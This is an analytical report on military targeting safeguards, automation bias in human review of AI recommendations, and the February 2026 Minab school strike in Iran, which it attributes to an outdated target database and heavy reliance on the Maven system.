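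The command considers whether to attack during validation, which is separate from vetting. It checks that the target fits the commander's aims and complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Staff also compare the target with the no-strike list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015, since replaced) required staff to assume that such places on a military base were still protected unless somebody had confirmed otherwise. A school could lose its protection if, for example, fighters stored weapons in it, but a senior commander or a designated deputy had to approve the change.

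The estimate of civilian harm came from five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected places within the weapon's range of effect?
3. Would another weapon or method reduce the harm?
4. How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive for the expected military gain, and does a higher commander need to decide?

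The 2015 edition changed the first question to reflect that identifying the target is not mainly the estimating analyst's job. This division of labour makes sense, but any mistake about what the building is carries over into the estimate. For example, an analyst estimating the harm to people around a building wrongly identified as a barracks has no reason to count children inside it.

| Check | What the instructions left open |
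|---|---|
| Vetting | Other agencies that a command invites don't have to vote, and a missing vote doesn't stop the process |
| Validation | The commander can delegate it |
| No-strike list | A commander can approve an attack on a site that has lost its protection |
| Civilian-harm estimate | Images should be under 90 days old, but a commander could extend this to 180 if nothing seemed to have changed |
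| Limit on expected civilian deaths | No longer part of doctrine since 2018 |

The law of war requires all feasible precautions, but what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including how much time there is. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* notes one firm-sounding rule, though its wording is only that agencies "should not" vet a target folder with no information on civilian harm.

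The 90-day rule covers only the images behind the civilian-harm estimate, and a footnote states that it sets no refresh date for the database. A building can therefore have a recent image but an old database entry for what it is. The 2016 standards asked commands to review the target lists of existing plans at least every three years. If buildings leave military use at 8% a year, as in the earlier example, about a fifth of the entries would go out of date between reviews.

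Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until last year, describes a stricter practice in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). He calls the supplied image and intelligence "just the start" and says the people planning the strike should corroborate them with other intelligence and look at the site, and the civilians around it, as close to real time as they can. He also says that relying on old images was common. Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) reports that the 2016 standards acknowledged that careless target development could cause strategic damage.

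### Two kinds of sensor

The consequences of acting on a wrong result are most extreme in nuclear early warning, where launching in response to a false alarm could start a nuclear war. American officers therefore look for signs of an attack from two physically different kinds of sensor before they treat it as real, a rule called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars bounce radio waves off the missiles several minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. An error in one is unlikely to appear in the other, since sunlight that dazzles an infrared camera won't produce a radar echo and an odd radar echo gives off no heat.

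Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000 but never miss an attack. If the satellites report missiles, the probability of an attack is about 1% before the radar result is known. If the radars independently report missiles too, it rises to about 91%. These invented figures show that an attack can still be unlikely after an alarm from an excellent sensor, because attacks are so rare.

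There were three well-known false alarms:

| Date | What showed an attack | What the other sources showed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Screens at the NORAD warning centre and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack | Satellite and radar stations reported nothing | Data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles launched from submarines, in numbers that kept changing | NORAD's own screens and the sensors showed nothing | A faulty computer chip put wrong numbers into routine messages |
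| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites reported one American missile, then four more | Ground radars saw nothing | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds |

In both American cases the sensors were right, and the error arose in the computers that combined or passed on their reports. Showing two sensors' reports on one screen would not have helped in 1979, because a simulated attack can include simulated reports from both. Officers resolved the alarm in about six minutes by bypassing the combined picture and contacting the warning stations directly. In 1980 they compared the screens at different headquarters and saw that the changing numbers did not fit an attack. The fault came back three days later. In both cases bomber or fighter crews had already begun to respond.

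The 1983 alarm was a true sensor error, and radar could not check it at first because real missiles would not yet have been in range. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, had to decide before it could. He thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later confirmed this when they detected no missiles. He admitted afterwards that he had not been sure.

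In July 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives proposed a similar rule for AI. Their *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require anyone using such a system to kill to verify its target with a secondary source for the first five years. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes this as a source that doesn't use AI. That is weaker than the early-warning rule, because an old target register would qualify, and an officer could look up the same wrong entry that misled the software. It would be better to require a different kind of source, based on a recent observation.

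### Experiments on human review

A reviewer's approval is a report, so it has a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 90% of a system's proposed targets are right. If a reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, and his approval raises the probability that a target is right to only 93%. If he approved only 10% of the wrong ones, his approval would raise it to nearly 99%. The value of his approval therefore depends on how often he catches the system's mistakes, and psychologists have measured how often people do this.

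*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, describes an early experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students using it followed the instruction about 65% of the time.

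Experts also follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. All groups graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced group on many images that they would probably have graded correctly alone.

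Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment based on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI and let them change their answers. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People's choices also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the aid's competence was described. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to officers. The pattern still suggests that a short introduction to a system could make its users worse at checking it.

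Time pressure leaves little chance to check a result before acting on it. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, after the system classified the jet as a missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide. According to +972, whose account the Israeli military disputes, officers spent around 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could hardly show whether he was a fighter. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind helped most, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't. A display that works in a test without time pressure may therefore not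 work in a crisis.

Explanations of an AI's answer help less than one would expect. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Confidence figures are somewhat better. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, they helped people judge when to trust the AI but didn't make the final decisions more accurate. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

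In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants either decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the answer with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. A targeting cell could copy the first version by having the reviewer describe the building from the raw images before seeing the system's label. This would take extra time on every target, including those the system labeled correctly.

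### Approval and control

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston discussed military AI at a congressional hearing (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses testified that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue similarly in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems speed up decisions while their recommendations are hard to verify independently. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang do not assume in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that the systems support their users, since some appear to diminish the human role.

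Defenders reply that people still make the decisions and that the machine gives them more time to make them well. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. In Task & Purpose, the retired officer Joseph Votel favours AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can, and David Deptula, also a retired officer, distinguishes AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike from AI that controls it.

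The defenders are right that staff could use the saved time for better checks. By Sankar's figures, and counting eight-hour weekdays, planning 1,000 strikes used to take about 4,000 hours of work and now takes four, which saves about four hours per strike. If staff spent a tenth of that time on checking, they would have another 24 minutes for each target, enough to look for the last observation behind a record and ask who disagrees with it. But a command can also use the saved time to strike more targets or employ fewer people. The Army's comparison of a 20-person cell with the 2,000 people of 2003 is about smaller staffs, and the Pentagon has cut its civilian-protection staff.

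Another defence, published in Small Wars Journal, is that human judgment has already shaped the mission through the commander's limits, so another person's click in the last second may add little. The operator may have been awake for 18 hours, with seconds to respond and no means of checking the system's work. This is a good argument against relying on the click, but early limits can't catch every mistake either. A rule against striking schools doesn't protect a school that the database lists as a barracks. Somebody has to check the site, using information that the system didn't supply, after the commander sets the limits and before launch.

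Officials could settle part of this dispute with figures on how long reviewers spend on each target, how many targets they reject, and how many planted errors they catch. Officials should already be able to collect these figures, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any for Maven.

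## The strike on the Minab school, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in south-eastern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the building as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it had become a school about ten years earlier.

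The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning from video, satellite images and interviews with people in touch with the families. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The strike came at around 10:45, according to the provincial governor, cited in a March report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press (AP) could not verify the number.

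The school shared a walled compound with a Guard base, and its building had once belonged to the base. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the block, which Just Security, a law journal, calls a lawful target. The error therefore concerned only the school building.

### How many people died

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
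|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | 150, adding up its own breakdown | "At least 110", though its 66 boys and 54 girls make 120 |
| Iranian state media, soon afterwards | 168 | Most |
| Letter from Democratic senators, July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Airwars, about four months after the strike | 157 identified, at most 168 | 123 |
| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |

The judiciary's figures come from Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), and the letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026). The Airwars count is the best available, because Airwars researchers spent months identifying the dead. It includes 26 school staff and five parents. The UN mission's figures are identical, so the mission may have used the same list, and the two counts shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation.

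Some of the higher numbers probably come from copying errors. A CNN report from July cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people, while other reports give 168 as the total. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts the toll at about 180. *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran strikes* (Gritten, 2026) gives a minimum of 177, but that figure combines Minab with a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, so it does not support the senators' 175. The mission counted 22 deaths at Lamerd, a strike that the United States denies carrying out.

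Nobody could check the numbers on the ground because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. Iran also made the number 168 a symbol, which its footballers wore on pins at the World Cup, so its officials have little reason to revise it.

### What the records showed

Before the strike, four kinds of information about the building existed in different places:

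| Information | What it showed | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | A Guard naval facility | In the record that planners had to treat as correct |
| Analyst's note from 2019 | Changes at the site | In a digital tool with no link to the database |
| Satellite images | A fence between the building and the base, new walls, a separate entrance, no watchtowers | In image archives |
| Public information | A school | Online, including in an Iranian business listing |

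The account of the note comes from June reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. That is a reason to take the building off the list, whereas a change at the site is only a reason to look again.

Either the note or the listing should have been enough to stop the strike. Suppose, using invented figures, that the database entry alone justified 99% confidence that the building was military. If a school listing at that address is 20 times as probable for a school as for a naval facility, the listing lowers that confidence to 83%. If the analyst's note is ten times as probable for a school, the note alone lowers it to 91%. Together they lower it to 33%, if the two are independent. An officer who considers a wrong strike 99 times as bad as a missed one would need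 at least 99% confidence to strike, and all three results fall below that.

Old imagery explains only part of the error. The planners' imagery was reportedly seven years old, but The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that the fence went up between 2013 and 2016. If both dates are right, the planners' imagery already showed the fence. Comparing it with an image from before 2013 would have helped more than getting a newer one, because the fence would have looked suspicious only to someone who knew it had been added.

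Association should have brought the four kinds of information together, since they all described one place. Software that compared them by location would have put "naval facility" beside "school". An analyst could then have treated this as a familiar kind of contradiction, in which a stored record conflicts with what every observer sees. But the note's tool had no link to the database, and the database didn't take in public information. Analysts reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

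### The database and its replacement

The target database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. It dates from the 1980s, according to The Decoder. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit of the plan to replace it, describes a system that could no longer meet current needs. People have to update its records by hand. It can't use machine learning or automation, and it has too little capacity for all the information forces need.

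MIDB also feeds hundreds of other tools for intelligence, planning and operations, including those that support targeting. A wrong entry therefore spreads automatically, but someone has to type in the correction. Only certain organisations, which the audit calls producers, create the authoritative records, while contributors supply the raw information. Someone who notices that a building has changed may therefore have to persuade another office to update the entry.

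In 2018, the DIA began building the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB. It planned for MARS to automate much of the data intake, detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB lacks. The agency released a basic version of the first of five modules, on infrastructure, in May 2020. It planned no major upgrade of MIDB in the meantime, so any delay to MARS would keep planners on the old system longer.

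GAO's main finding was that the agency had no comprehensive plan for involving the commands and agencies that would use MARS. Some of them didn't know whether their feedback affected which features the developers chose. GAO's only recommendation was that the agency write such a plan, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed. The audit covered the risks to the new system and the agency's dealings with its users, but it didn't set out to measure how many MIDB entries were wrong, the number a planner in 2026 most needed.

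By the time of the strike, the transition was years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were already 10 or 20 years old. Asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson said in general terms that the agency's analysts do thorough work.

### The checks before the strike

Planners had probably chosen the compound long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual practice, citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign. Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites, which military lawyers also examine. Reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new images. It isn't clear whether anyone requested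 this comparison for the Minab strike.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the platform for developing targets included alerts to re-verify old information. Two sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If so, the commanders had reason to doubt the entry, even if they didn't know that the building was a school.

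It is still unclear whether intelligence agencies vetted the target. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has confirmed that the review included vetting. A vetting vote would have caught the error only if one of the agencies had checked the tool that held the note or looked at the site itself, because agencies that relied on MIDB would have repeated its error.

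The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told AP that the list was well known there to be out of date. Checking one outdated list against another won't reveal a school that both have missed. Civilian-harm specialists also didn't assess the site before the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

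### Rival explanations

Albergotti's mid-March article blames people. Its sources say analysts missed changes in the imagery and either overlooked public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people, and an internet search would have turned up the school.

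Bloomberg's September investigation complicates that argument. People involved in the military's internal review said that Maven Smart System recommended the site as a target for the first day, when military records still labelled it a Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. According to Klare, senior officials had already confirmed that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. If software treats a register as correct, it will repeat the register's mistakes even if it could have interpreted the imagery well.

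The role of the language model inside Maven is less clear. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that language models scan and summarise documents and are incapable of making targeting decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

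Other officials blame cuts to civilian protection. Congress ordered the creation of Bryant's centre in late 2022. After taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced its staff, which stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) also links the strike to the centre's reduced size.

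These explanations are compatible, since each concerns a different point at which somebody could have stopped the error. Maven did not create the database entry, and the cuts can't explain it, because it had been wrong for years before Hegseth arrived. The no-strike list was also already out of date. But the cuts may explain why nobody whose job was to look for civilians looked at this building.

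It is harder to say whether planners working without Maven would have found the school. Earlier reviewers had more time and didn't correct the entry, which suggests that slower work alone would not have been enough. But a planner who assembles the case for a target by hand has more chances to notice that the newest picture is seven years old. The bypassed warnings point to haste as a separate cause, because a commander in a hurry can ignore an alert whether a person or a program compiled the list.

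### Who says so

Outsiders can use satellite images and public listings to check that the building was a school and that a fence separated it from the base. Nearly everything reported about what happened inside the US military comes from unnamed officials. That includes the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings, Maven's recommendation and the staff's excessive trust in it. Several news organisations cite such officials, but some may be relying on the same people, and readers can't tell.

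The outdated-intelligence explanation also shows how one account can look like several. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to a New York Times report that relied on people briefed on the military's inquiry. The UN mission later wrote that credible civil society organisations considered outdated intelligence one of the most likely explanations. If those organisations relied on the same news reports, their agreement adds little to what the people briefed on the inquiry first said.

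The military has publicly admitted little. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Retired general David Petraeus has said he also believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true if Maven processed the entry as designed, but it doesn't answer the claim that people trusted the result too much.

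President Trump first blamed Iran. In the summer he said "I don't think it was us", then acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

### The inquiries

In September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. This means that somebody aimed at the building, but they may not have known it was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was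 a war crime. That standard is lower than a criminal court would require, and the report isn't legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. American forces normally assess a strike in three phases. The first two, which check whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this third phase by early July, which they called unprecedented for a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it.

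That general submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". In October Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

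The delay does practical as well as political harm. CNN's sources said Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from those interviews which entries or checks to distrust.

### What has changed in Maven

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source data, and it has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise strikes. Measured against the steps at Minab, the changes would probably have caught some failures and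 not others:

| Step | Failure at Minab | Would the changes have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | The analyst's note went into an unlinked tool | Only if that tool now feeds Maven |
| Association | Nobody compared the entry with public information about the same place | Probably, since the school was easy to find online |
| Rating | Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence | Not if they can bypass the new flags too |
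| Combining | Maven recommended the site while records still labelled it military | Probably, if the label now has to agree with other evidence |
| Contradictions | Planners never saw that the sources disagreed | Probably |
| Checking against ground truth | Nobody has published an error rate for the database | No |
| Decision | Vetting is unconfirmed, and harm specialists were absent | Partly, through the refresh before a strike |

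Commanders could have used an error rate to judge how far to trust the whole list. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. If officers had checked 300 randomly chosen targets against current imagery and found no mistakes, up to about 1% of the list, or about 30 targets, could still have been wrong. If they had found several mistakes, they would have had a reason to delay that no single warning could provide.

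Flags take time to review. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 planned targets are no longer military, and that Maven flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would produce about 176 flags, of which 27 would be right. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 88 hours, which is little compared with the harm from 27 wrong strikes. But about five in six flags would be false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to start dismissing them. Maven would also miss three of the outdated targets, and officers might trust those more than before because they had no flag.

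Opponents could also add false entries to open-source data, such as a fictitious school inside a real base. That risk is tolerable as long as a flag prompts analysts to re-examine the target rather than remove it automatically. Minab had the opposite problem, since the public information was right and the official record was wrong.

The largest remaining gap is that Maven can't correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases. If an analyst uses it to discover that a barracks is now a clinic, somebody still has to change the entry separately. Until then, other tools that draw on MIDB will still show a barracks, and the analyst's discovery will be in much the same position as the 2019 note.
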